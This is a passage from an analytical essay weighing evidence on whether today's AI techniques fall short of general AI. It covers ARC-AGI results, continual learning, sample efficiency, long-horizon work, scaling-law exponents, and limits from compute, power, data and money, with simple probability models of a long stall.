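Suppose he was 80 per cent sure of slow progress, gave models a 50 per cent chance of a high score, and would have become 90 per cent sure of slow progress after a failure. A high score should then lower his confidence to 70 per cent. If he had instead been 90 per cent sure that models would get a high score, his confidence would need to fall only to about 79 per cent. He did hope for a solution within a few years, so he may need to change his view only slightly to be consistent. But he can no longer cite ARC-AGI-2 as a weakness. His other reasons, such as the lack of any clear effect on productivity, must be judged separately.

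### Changing the test after the result

The ARC Prize Foundation has replaced its test twice and is already thinking about a fourth, possibly of open-ended invention. Critics can fairly ask whether any result would satisfy it. But the foundation had described its target as a moving one even before Astra was released, and it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also admitted that its expectation about action efficiency had failed, which shows that it still learns from the tests it replaces.

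Repairing a test can be legitimate too. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch, the foundation compared models with the second-best of ten people. By April it had switched to roughly the median of those who finished. This made the baseline easier to match, but the change applied to every model and came while all the scores were still close to zero. After OpenAI complained about memory, the foundation added the second harness and kept reporting results from the first, so readers can see the difference.

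A view is unfalsifiable if its holder counts every failure as evidence for it but no success as evidence against it. A sceptic who cited low scores on ARC-AGI-2, then on ARC-AGI-3, and now waits for a fourth version has to say beforehand what score on it would change his mind, and by how much. Low scores at launch are weak evidence anyway, because the designers look for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard. How long a test stays difficult is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, but AI systems took 16 months to reach 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and about half a year to reach 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. Some of the shortening is because companies now prepare for such tests sooner, but these results would be unlikely if the field had run out of ideas.

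Reported failures also go out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose treating a measured limitation as evidence about one model on one date, and repeating the test whenever new models arrive. This rule is sound. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and about three months later Sol scored 7.8 per cent, so an essay that used the first score as proof of a missing ability would by then have been out of date. Retests should use new problems, since developers may have trained on the published ones, and should let each model use its normal memory.

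Optimists can abuse this rule by dismissing every failure with a promise that the next model will succeed, so retests have to count whether models pass or fail. If five or six successive models failed on the same kind of problem, even with their usual tools and heavy spending to fix the weakness, that would be far better evidence of a limit in current techniques than any single low score.

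## Abilities that may need new ideas

Critics of current techniques most often name five abilities that they expect models to keep lacking: learning after release, learning from few examples, judging work that no program can check, staying on task for weeks, and forming new concepts. In each case they blame how developers build and train models today, so more compute alone would not supply the ability. If they are right about even one ability that most jobs require, the shortfall claim is true. Whether the shortfall would last for decades depends on how many new ideas the field needs and how quickly it finds them.

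### Learning after release

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience once a system is in use. A new employee gets better at the job over months, but a language model does not, because developers freeze its parameters before release. Whatever it picks up during a task exists only in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and the next session starts with an empty one. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says this is one reason nobody can yet employ an AI agent as they would an intern. He compares the context window to working memory, and the parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. He thinks people turn part of the day's working memory into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and that models have no equivalent.

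Patel roughly estimated how much more space a model uses per token in its context window than in its parameters. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters have room for about 0.07 bits per training token. Each token in the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space rather than useful knowledge, but they help explain why models seem to learn quickly within a conversation, and why keeping a year of work in the window would take so much memory.

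The obvious remedy is to go on training the model after release. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) defines as a rapid loss of performance on earlier data when a model trains on new data. A training step moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new material, L_new. To a first approximation, it changes the loss on the old material by

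ΔL_old ≈ −η × (∇L_old · ∇L_new),

where η is the size of the step and each ∇ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two directions conflict, the product in brackets is negative and the old loss goes up. Nothing in the step prevents this, because the algorithm sees only the new material. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old examples or by confining the change to a small set of added parameters. In practice they update their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

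*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested how well Qwen3 models, taught twenty facts one after another, could still use the earlier ones. Varied training examples helped the models apply a new fact to unseen questions more than repeating the same wording did. When a model stopped using an old fact, the right answer was sometimes still more probable than before the model was trained on that fact. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve knowledge, which could be easier to repair than a loss of it. But a new employee learns thousands of things, many of them skills rather than facts, so success with twenty facts would not show that continual learning was nearly solved.

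Sceptics can point out that researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and still have no general solution. But for most of that time, few people had a model worth updating. Work on the problem is now intense, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites at least eight papers from that year.

There may also be non-technical reasons that products don't learn. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification. Customers and auditors test one model file, and their reports no longer apply once its parameters change. A company might therefore keep its models frozen even if it knew how to update them safely, so the lack of continual learning in products is weaker evidence of a technical limit than it appears.

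Optimists mainly reply that models may not need to change their parameters, because they can write notes, search them later and summarise old material. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that such memory can be enough for a small game, but not that it would be enough for a job that lasts a year.

A forum commenter on Thane Ruthenis's essay *A Bear Case*, probably Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, explains why a year could be different. In the commenter's example, Alice is halfway through a project when her employer replaces her with Bob, who is just as clever. If Bob can carry on after a short talk and a look at her notes, the commenter predicts, future language models will probably manage such a project too. In many projects he can't, because Alice has built up hundreds of connected ideas about this customer, this software and these constraints, none of which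 are on the internet. The commenter concedes that models absorb such details faster than people do in the first few minutes, but people go on improving for months, and the commenter expects models to struggle with this "now and forever".

### Learning from few examples

Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one matters because many kinds of work produce little data. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) gives psychotherapy as an example. Hardly any recordings of sessions exist because of privacy, so a system that needs thousands of times more examples than a student does could never learn the job from them.

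The post's main evidence is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After imitating human games, AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. For comparison, the post assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, a large overestimate that adds up to about 23 years of play. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as that.

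However, AlphaStar dates from 2019 and started without the broad knowledge that a language model gets from pretraining. A fairer comparison would count only the practice a trained model needs on a new task. Astra may have trained on similar games, but its efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 still contradicts any general claim that AI needs thousands of times more experience than people to learn something new.

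In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, described to Patel two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

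A common objection is that evolution gave people an advantage. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. He cites an observation by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that people learn to drive in about ten hours, but adds that a five-year-old already sees well enough to recognise cars. However, people also quickly learn algebra and programming, which our ancestors did not do. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not just better built-in knowledge. This is plausible but not conclusive, since algebra may reuse abilities that evolved for language or planning.

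Patel and Karpathy describe Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, as wanting AI to learn from experience as animals do, without first imitating human text. Karpathy objects that animals do not start from nothing, since a zebra runs within minutes of birth. Patel replies that three gigabytes of DNA cannot hold the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution must have supplied mostly a way to learn rather than knowledge. If Patel is right, the human brain shows that there is a much more efficient learning method to be found. That supports the shortfall claim and gives some reason to expect a successor.

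Karpathy encountered a related weakness in October 2025, when he wrote a small program for building a chatbot. He had written his own routine to combine results from eight processors, and AI coding agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one, although they had access to his code. He suspects that models rely too heavily on memorized knowledge, and would do better with less of it and the same problem-solving ability. This is one programmer's experience with models that are now more than a year old. Anyone could repeat the test with an unusual program and a current model.

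### Judging work that no program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and for much work no program can supply one. Even where a score exists, it gives the model little information, a problem Karpathy calls "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat every step in the three successful attempts, including the mistakes it later corrected.

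The width of the straw is easy to calculate. If the chance of success is p, a pass or fail carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. With p at 3 per cent, H is about 0.19 bits, for an attempt that may run to thousands of steps. If each attempt took weeks, developers would also have to wait weeks for each verdict.

Sutskever suggests using a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well the task is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says reinforcement learning could achieve the same results without them, more slowly. He thinks the more fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

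Much therefore depends on whether training on mathematics and programming improves other work. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted no meaningful improvement. He also thinks that mathematics and programming contain more unverifiable work than people assume. Even when a proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, someone must still judge whether it was worth proving. Similarly, a program can pass every test of its specification without doing what the customer had in mind.

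Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects the opposite. He thinks models trained in enough varied environments will pick up general skills that they can use anywhere, such as planning and noticing when they are stuck. Developers can also have a second AI judge each attempt against written guidelines, so training can cover work without a right answer. Ruthenis expects only a limited, one-off gain from this.

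The results so far are inconclusive. The acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly in mathematics and programming, which fits Ruthenis's view. Models have also improved at unfamiliar games, and OpenAI reports a strong result for its newest model on multistep professional work, but these gains may not come from transfer. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams that keep adding new training environments, and he thinks they often take inspiration from the tests on which they want to look good. If a model gets better at spreadsheets after training on them, that improvement is not evidence of transfer from mathematics.

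For many jobs the distinction may not matter, because developers can build an environment for each important kind of task. The distinction matters a lot where success takes years to show, or where experts disagree about what counts as success. In Patel's example, a woman starts a business and finds out after ten years whether it has succeeded. She has become much wiser along the way, but a training method that relied on the final result would have given her a single lesson.

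### Staying on course for weeks

Ruthenis mainly argues that language models lose their way in long projects because they rely on templates, meaning patterns of problems and solutions from their training. He thinks a language model has a huge store of these and handles a new task by finding the closest ones and adjusting them, whereas a person can build a fresh mental model of the problem and keep refining it until it fits. He compares the person to someone colouring an irregular shape exactly with a pencil, and the language model to someone covering it with a collage of paper cut-outs. More cut-outs bring the collage closer to the shape, but irregular shapes require ever larger collections. On his account, the work in a long project eventually becomes too particular for any template, and better training only postpones when this happens.

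Ruthenis and Kokotajlo argued about this online around the beginning of 2025. Ruthenis listed four things models seemed stubbornly bad at: innovation, reliability, solving problems that match no template, and making good use of extra time. He said improvement on these had been about zero from GPT-3 to o1. Kokotajlo replied that steady progress from a low starting level would have given Ruthenis the same impression. If GPT-2 had been four standard deviations below the average person at these things, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one, Ruthenis would still have seen no striking innovations from any of them.

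A small calculation shows how such impressions can mislead. Suppose the quality of a model's attempts varies by one standard deviation around its average. The share of attempts that match an average person would then be 0.003 per cent for GPT-2, 0.1 per cent for GPT-3, 2 per cent for GPT-4 and 16 per cent for o1, and the next equal step would take it to 50 per cent. A user would notice almost no improvement over the first three generations, then a great deal over the next two. But the same early record would also fit a model that was never going to improve, so Kokotajlo's reply weakens Ruthenis's evidence but doesn't prove him wrong.

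They also tried to agree on a test. Ruthenis first suggested that a model should invent a new field of science, but Kokotajlo objected that by then it would be too late to prepare. Ruthenis then proposed three conditions. The difficulty of the research problems a model can solve should grow more or less without limit as it gets more time to think. It should grow much faster with longer thinking than with more copies working side by side. Human supervision should stay constant or grow very slowly. He excluded mathematics benchmarks because a model could pass them by producing many candidate proofs and checking each one.

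Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* in March 2025, and in the comments he put his confidence in its general picture at about 80 per cent. He and Kokotajlo agreed there that their main disagreement was over whether models were getting better at pursuing goals over long periods in any field. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the longest time horizon in METR's data rose from about one hour to about 12, which is hard to reconcile with zero progress. But Ruthenis had discounted METR's tasks as unrealistically tidy and had predicted larger sets of templates and somewhat longer tasks, so he can accept some increase and keep his theory. His remark that game-playing agents get stuck in loops has held up less well, given Astra's near-perfect score on games it had not seen.

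No public result clearly meets his three conditions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on copies of a model working in parallel, and a program could check the result. Dario Amodei has said that models still can't create their own successors without human involvement, which suggests that the supervision condition isn't met either, at least for AI research. Kokotajlo was probably right that models were making real progress from a low base, but it is still unclear whether that progress extends to weeks of untidy work.

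Ruthenis also made an exception for mathematics. He mostly expected AI to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, but did not expect it to "solve" mathematics as a whole, and wrote that if it did, his other predictions might be wrong. AI has not done so, and it failed on most of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's trial. But it has come much closer than he seems to have expected, which by his own reasoning should make him less confident in his other predictions.

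### Forming new concepts

The hardest ability to test is forming a new concept, which critics define as an idea that does more than recombine familiar ones and makes a problem easier to think about. Ruthenis believes models can produce such ideas by accident but can't recognise the good ones. He says that when a brainstorm with a chatbot goes well, it is the user who picks out the promising idea, and that the model alone would pick it no more often than chance.

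*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* made the bolder claim in November 2025 that the trillions of tokens language models had produced did not contain one correct and new idea in any academic field. Within a year, mathematicians had confirmed Anthropic's partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis. At least in mathematics, models can now produce correct and new results. But people had chosen the question in that case, and a result can be new without introducing a concept that others will use for decades.

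Few human researchers introduce such concepts either, and most jobs don't require them. A system could do nearly all the cognitive work people do without founding a branch of physics. Smaller inventions are more relevant, such as a programmer's new way of organising a confusing piece of software, or a manager's realisation that two departments are solving the same problem. If models can't make those, they would fall short in a large share of skilled work. An evaluator could test this by collecting proposals from models and people for real projects that need reorganising, hiding which came from AI, and asking experienced people which ones they would adopt.

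### Who expects a long wait

Most of these critics expect a successor within years rather than decades. Ruthenis guesses the missing insights will take 5 to 15 years, and says they may be a completely new approach or only a slight change to existing models. Karpathy calls the problems difficult but tractable and estimates they will take about a decade to solve. Fortune (2025) reported this as a forecast that AGI is at least a decade away, but his answer to Patel was about agents that could work like an employee. He admits the figure is an intuition based on some 15 years in the field. Sutskever did not tell Patel what the missing principle is, but he thinks human abilities prove there is one. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to look for it.

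Sutton favours learning from experience, while LeCun favours systems that learn how the physical world works, largely from video. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* is more pessimistic. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand, and says the necessary knowledge might come soon or might take much longer than 100 years. This allows for a long stall but does not predict one. Some readers of *A Bear Case* were also less hopeful than Ruthenis. One thought a wait of decades was plausible, though perhaps less likely than not, and pointed out that the field might need more than one breakthrough.

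### How a shortfall could last for decades

The number of breakthroughs matters a great deal, as a simple model shows. Suppose that they arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that general AI needs k of them. The wait exceeds t years if fewer than k have arrived by then, which has the probability

P(wait > t) = e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

If breakthroughs come once every five years on average, λt is 4 after 20 years. If general AI needs one breakthrough, the chance that it takes more than 20 years is e^(−4), or about 2 per cent. If it needs three, the chance is e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 8), or about 24 per cent. The rates in this table are illustrative.

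| Breakthroughs needed | One every 2.5 years | One every 5 years | One every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 2% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 9% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 24% | 68% |
| 5 | 10% | 63% | 95% |

Karpathy's memories offer a rough check on the rate. He says he has lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in about 15 years, or one every five to seven and a half years. At the slower rate, the chance of waiting more than 20 years for three breakthroughs is 50 per cent. But a rate based on two or three events is very uncertain, and not every shift would supply something that general AI needs. One that he lists, the enthusiasm for training agents on video games, was in his opinion a misstep.

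Because nobody knows how many breakthroughs are necessary, a forecaster has to average over the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance to one, 30 per cent to two and 20 per cent to three, and expects an average of one breakthrough every five years. The chance of waiting more than 20 years is then about 8 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the case where three are needed. The 8 per cent is the second factor in the formula for a long stall, so a forecaster who is 70 per cent sure of a shortfall would put the chance of a long stall at about 6 per cent.

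Five missing abilities don't necessarily require five breakthroughs, because several may have the same cause. Ruthenis and Kokotajlo both suspected that one factor explained most of the four weaknesses on Ruthenis's list. Sutskever thinks poor generalisation is the fundamental problem. A system that learnt from a few examples, as people do, would probably also learn more easily on the job. Karpathy, however, compares today's networks to one kind of brain tissue and lists other parts of the brain with no clear counterpart in AI, such as the hippocampus, which helps to form new memories. Many breakthroughs could be needed if each of those parts requires its own invention, or none if notes, tools and more varied training tasks turn out to be good enough.

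The formula also assumes that researchers solve the problems one after another. If separate groups worked on three problems in parallel, each taking five years on average, the chance that at least one would remain unsolved after 20 years would be 1 − (1 − e^(−4))³, or about 5 per cent instead of 24. Karpathy's experience suggests that at least some problems can't be solved until others have been. At OpenAI he worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse years before language models were good enough, and the agents learnt almost nothing because they so rarely came across a reward by chance. Today's computer-using agents work much better because developers build them on top of language models.

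A new idea also takes time to develop into a finished system. Sceptics often regard seven years as far too short for this. Byrnes replies that in 2018 the language-model approach amounted to a paper or two that hardly anyone took seriously, and seven years later such models could pass almost any written exam. He thinks the next approach could develop even faster, because chips, software and expertise are now far more plentiful. His example shows that seven years can bring enormous progress, though they did not bring general AI. If development took seven years after the last breakthrough, only 13 of the 20 years would be left for finding the ideas. If breakthroughs came every five years on average, the chance of missing the deadline would then rise from 2 to 7 per cent if one were needed, and from 24 to 52 per cent if three were needed.

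Help from AI could shorten the wait. If AI doubled the rate of breakthroughs from one every ten years to one every five, the chance of waiting more than 20 years for three of them would fall from 68 to 24 per cent. Another doubling would take it to about 1 per cent. Whether AI can do this depends on what holds research back. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments, an AI that makes the coding ten times faster raises their output only by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Ruthenis accepted that AI might double researchers' productivity but not that it would raise it tenfold, arguing that the hard part is choosing the right idea. Optimists reply that researchers would reorganise their work to spend less time waiting, and that AI could suggest reasonable experiments even without great insight.

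Sutskever also thinks ideas are scarcer than compute. He recalls that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He thinks the success of scaling led every company to do the same thing, so there are now more companies than ideas. If he is right, the field may find new ideas faster than it has in the past once more people look for alternatives. But AI that only speeds up coding would then help less with that search than the companies hope.

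The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is unlikely over 20 years. A visible shortfall might push researchers towards new approaches and raise the rate. It might also drive investors away, which would lower the rate because even small experiments need paid staff. Patel also pointed out that people were convinced by the transformer only as they tested it with more and more compute.

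## Limits on compute, data and money

Testing new ideas takes computers and money, and scaling up existing techniques takes far more of both. The training compute of leading models can't keep quadrupling every year for decades, so the chance of a long stall depends partly on whether current techniques reach general AI before that growth ends, and on how much progress slows if they don't.

### The scaling law and its exponents

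The simplest scaling law is

L(N) = A / N^α.

L is the loss, and N is a resource, which can be the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute. Each resource has its own A, which sets the height of the curve, and its own exponent α, which sets how quickly the loss falls as N grows. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply N by 2^(1/α).

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, put the usual scaling exponents for language models between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.10, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. At 0.05, it takes about a million times the resources. Most methods for solving physical equations on a grid have an exponent of 2, so halving their error takes only 1.4 times the resources. Even random sampling, which is considered slow, needs four times. Succi and colleagues conclude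 that scaling is unsustainable, mainly because of the energy it would use.

These multiples apply to the whole loss, and part of the loss can never disappear because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training will tell a model which name follows "my sister is called". A more careful formula therefore includes a floor:

L(N) = L∞ + B / N^a.

L∞ is the floor, or irreducible loss, and B / N^a is the reducible error, which shrinks as resources increase. When researchers fit the floor separately, the exponent a is about one third, so halving the reducible error takes only eight times the resources.

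The two exponents can describe the same data. A curve flattens as it nears its floor, so fitting the simpler formula to the flat part gives a small exponent. Succi and colleagues show that if the floor is 1 per cent of the starting loss, the small exponents apply once N passes about a million, far below the size of modern training runs. They argue that the floor changes nothing, since the total loss still falls very slowly.

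They are right about the total loss, but it is a poor measure of what remains to be learnt, because a model that had learnt everything in the data would still have a loss of L∞. If a model's loss is already less than twice L∞, halving it is impossible.

Developers also don't need to halve the loss to get new abilities. OpenAI's recent model has a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The resources needed to reach 0.69 depend on the floor and the exponent, and the table's values for both are assumptions.

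| Assumed floor | Assumed exponent | Resources needed to get from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.6 times |
| None | 0.05 | 6.9 times |
| 0.50 | 1/3 | 2.6 times |
| 0.65 | 1/3 | 21 times |
| 0.70 | Any | Impossible |

OpenAI has not published a floor for its evaluation set. It has called on other developers to release similar figures, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*. If developers all used the same texts, outsiders could estimate the floor much better.

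To explain why the exponents are so small, Succi and colleagues favour a theory by Sharma and Kaplan in which α is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. In this theory, a network learns a smooth surface by joining known points with straight lines. Halving the distance between points cuts the squared error sixteenfold but takes 2^d times as many points. With d at about 100, their rough figure for language models, α is 0.04 and halving the error takes about 34 million times the resources.

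They call this a toy theory. If it is roughly right, a bigger network of the same kind won't improve the exponent, because d is a property of the data. But the 4 comes from joining the points with straight lines, and a method that used smoother curves would have a larger number there. The theory therefore gives some support to the shortfall claim and suggests one thing a successor might change.

### Why error is not capability

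A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens and a few of them can decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and its correctness depends on ten of them. If the model's probability for each of those ten rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the average loss falls by only 0.006, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent.

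Loss can also fall without making a model more useful, for example if the model gets better at predicting the layout of old web pages. Reinforcement learning makes loss an even less reliable measure of usefulness, because it rewards models for completing tasks rather than predicting tokens.

A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with both rapid progress and a long stall. Suppose the floor is 0.65. If general AI needed a loss of 0.69, current techniques could reach it with about 21 times today's resources. If it needed 0.66, the reducible error would have to shrink from 0.11 to 0.01, which would take 1,331 times today's resources. If it needed 0.60, current techniques could never reach it. The curve would look the same today in all three cases, and also if general AI depended on something that loss doesn't measure.

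### How far each input can stretch

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for about 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which cost $10,000 each. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training runs with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would be feasible by 2030.

A rough calculation makes that estimate easier to judge. Such a run would need 250 million A100 chips running for 100 days. The A100 dates from 2020, and the computing power of leading chips has grown by about 35 per cent a year. If that continues, a chip from 2030 would be about 20 times as fast as an A100, and some four million of them could finish the run in 300 days. If each one used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would need about six gigawatts.

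The news site Quartz reports that AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly what New York State uses at peak demand. A single run of the size Epoch estimates would need about a fifth of that, so it still looks physically possible. This doesn't show whether anyone will pay for it.

Since 2024, developers have put a much larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning and running models, so the size of the largest pretraining run is a less complete measure of their effort. The supply of compute has also grown quickly. According to the website Corsummit, which cites Stanford University's yearly AI Index, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The site also gives a 30-fold rise since 2021, which over four years would be only 2.3 times a year, so the exact rate is uncertain.

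Even the higher rate is slower than fivefold growth in the largest training runs. If those runs grew fivefold a year and the world's compute grew 3.3-fold, each year's largest run would use one and a half times the previous year's share of the total. If that share started at 2 per cent, it would reach 100 per cent in a little over nine years. Well before then, training would compete for chips with the paying customers who fund it.

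Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly than spending. If AI data centres doubled their capacity every year, they would pass 900 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about twice the average electricity use of the United States. Local opposition has also become a serious obstacle. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Companies can build elsewhere or generate their own power, so these votes are more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to stop it.

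Most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* describes this as a critical dependency, even with new factories in the United States. In early 2025 TSMC still used most of its best production capacity for mobile phones. By one estimate, it could make five times as many AI chips fairly comfortably, but making 50 times as many would be very hard. If the world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year and each chip gets 35 per cent faster annually, the number of chips has to grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the fivefold level in less than two years and the 50-fold level in a little over four.

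Text is probably the tightest limit on pretraining. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review cites estimates that GPT-4 learnt from about ten trillion words. The compute for a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and developers usually get the best results by increasing both equally. A run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would therefore use about 100 times the data, or 1,000 trillion words. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, or some 225 trillion words. Developers can reuse text a few times and add images and video, but they can't get 1,000 trillion words of new human text.

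The obvious substitute for real data is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. According to the AI Index, as summarised in Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, mixing synthetic with real data can speed up pretraining, but the resulting models don't outperform those trained on good real data. The AI Index also found that training on synthetic data alone works only in narrower or smaller settings. Data Stewards warns that apparently exponential progress may be approaching a limit set by data.

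Synthetic data works much better when a program can discard the wrong solutions, because a model trained only on the correct ones can outperform the model that produced them. A shortage of human text therefore matters less for programming and mathematics than for work that no program can check, where critics already expect current techniques to do poorly.

The last limit is money, which pays for all the other inputs. Suppose a dollar buys 35 per cent more computation each year. For compute to grow fivefold each year, spending would then have to grow 3.7-fold each year, which would turn a $1 billion training run into a $700 billion one in five years. If spending grew by only 11 per cent a year, compute would grow by 50 per cent a year, so that is a reasonable guess for its growth after the investment boom ends.

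There are already signs of strain. Mint, citing the AI Index, puts American AI investment at $285.9 billion. In an informal poll at a November industry summit, reported by the newsletter Newcomer, 80 per cent of respondents thought AI was in a bubble that would probably deflate in 2027 or later. Those present were founders and investors, who have little reason to criticise the industry, but such a poll measures only mood. The same people were almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's flotation.

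### General AI by about 2030, or much later

If all these inputs slow at around the same time, the next few years matter more than later ones. A forecaster who made this argument in 2025 expected money, power, chips and the supply of researchers to become bottlenecks between 2028 and 2032. Either AI would be capable enough by then to fund further growth and help with research, or progress would slow a great deal. He considered the two outcomes about equally likely, though his estimate for the first moved between 30 and 80 per cent from day to day.

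His first future requires AI to have transformative effects by around 2030, in particular by contributing meaningfully to AI research, which is a lower bar than general AI as defined here. He expected it to take longer to build systems that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than people. Anyone who applies his even odds to general AI is therefore more optimistic than he was.

The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. If compute grows by a factor g each year, a 10,000-fold increase takes

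T = ln 10,000 / ln g

years. At five times a year, T is 5.7 years. At 1.5 times a year it is 22.7 years, longer than a long stall.

The yearly chance of achieving general AI should also fall when growth in compute slows. Suppose nobody knows how much compute general AI needs, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to achieve it. The chance in any year is then proportional to ln g, where g is the factor by which compute grows each year, so it drops to a quarter when g falls from 5 to 1.5. A forecaster who gives general AI a 10 per cent chance each year at today's growth would give it 2.5 per cent after the slowdown. If growth slowed four years from now, the chance that general AI takes at least twenty years from today would be 44 per cent, compared with 12 per cent without the slowdown.

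Slower growth in inputs can therefore make a long stall several times as likely without any technical surprise. Such a stall would count as a shortfall, because the techniques would need more compute than the world was willing to buy. But the calculation assumes that only compute matters.

### What efficiency gains change

Better algorithms get the same performance from less compute. According to the OECD paper, the compute needed halves about every eight months, which amounts to a gain of 2.8 times a year. Multiplying this gain by the growth in physical compute gives the growth in "effective compute". The table shows how long a 10,000-fold increase takes under different assumptions.

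| Growth in physical compute | No efficiency gains | Gains of 2.8 times a year | Gains of 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 22.7 years | 6.4 years | 13.8 years |

If efficiency gains continued at their historical rate, a sharp slowdown in compute would delay progress by about three years compared with today's pace. In the waiting-time example above, the yearly chance would fall from 10 to about 5.5 per cent, and the chance of waiting at least twenty years would fall from 44 to 26 per cent.

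The historical rate of efficiency gains probably depends on compute, however. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and they can confirm some improvements only in large models. If compute grows more slowly, so will the number and size of the experiments. The research workforce can't grow at its recent pace for long either. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in early 2025. Three more tenfold increases would give it three million. AI systems could take over much of the research, which might keep efficiency gains going after the supply of people runs short, but those systems would also need compute.

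The same reasoning gives a rough model of time horizons under slower compute growth. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months while training compute grew fivefold a year, so that each doubling came with about 2.6 times as much compute, and that efficiency gains rise and fall with compute. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead, each doubling would take 28 months. Growing from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 to 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's work, would take 9.7 doublings.

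| Assumption | Time to reach 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 5 times a year | 5.7 years |
| Compute growth falls to 1.5 times a year, efficiency gains keep their old pace | 10 years |
| Compute growth falls to 1.5 times a year, efficiency gains slow with it | 22 years |

The model starts from the older, slower trend. If it used METR's figure of 89 days per doubling since 2024, the number in the last row would fall from 22 years to about nine. Which trend predicts better depends on whether the speed-up since 2024 can be repeated, though Claude Opus 4.6 has already exceeded what the older trend predicted.

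### The cost of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to think the speed-up was partly a one-off. Much of it came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, and he argues that both take a lot of compute for the improvement they bring. From OpenAI's published results for o1, he inferred that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning produced the same gain as 100 times as much reasoning when the model is used. This poor return fits Karpathy's complaint that reinforcement learning gets too little feedback from each attempt.

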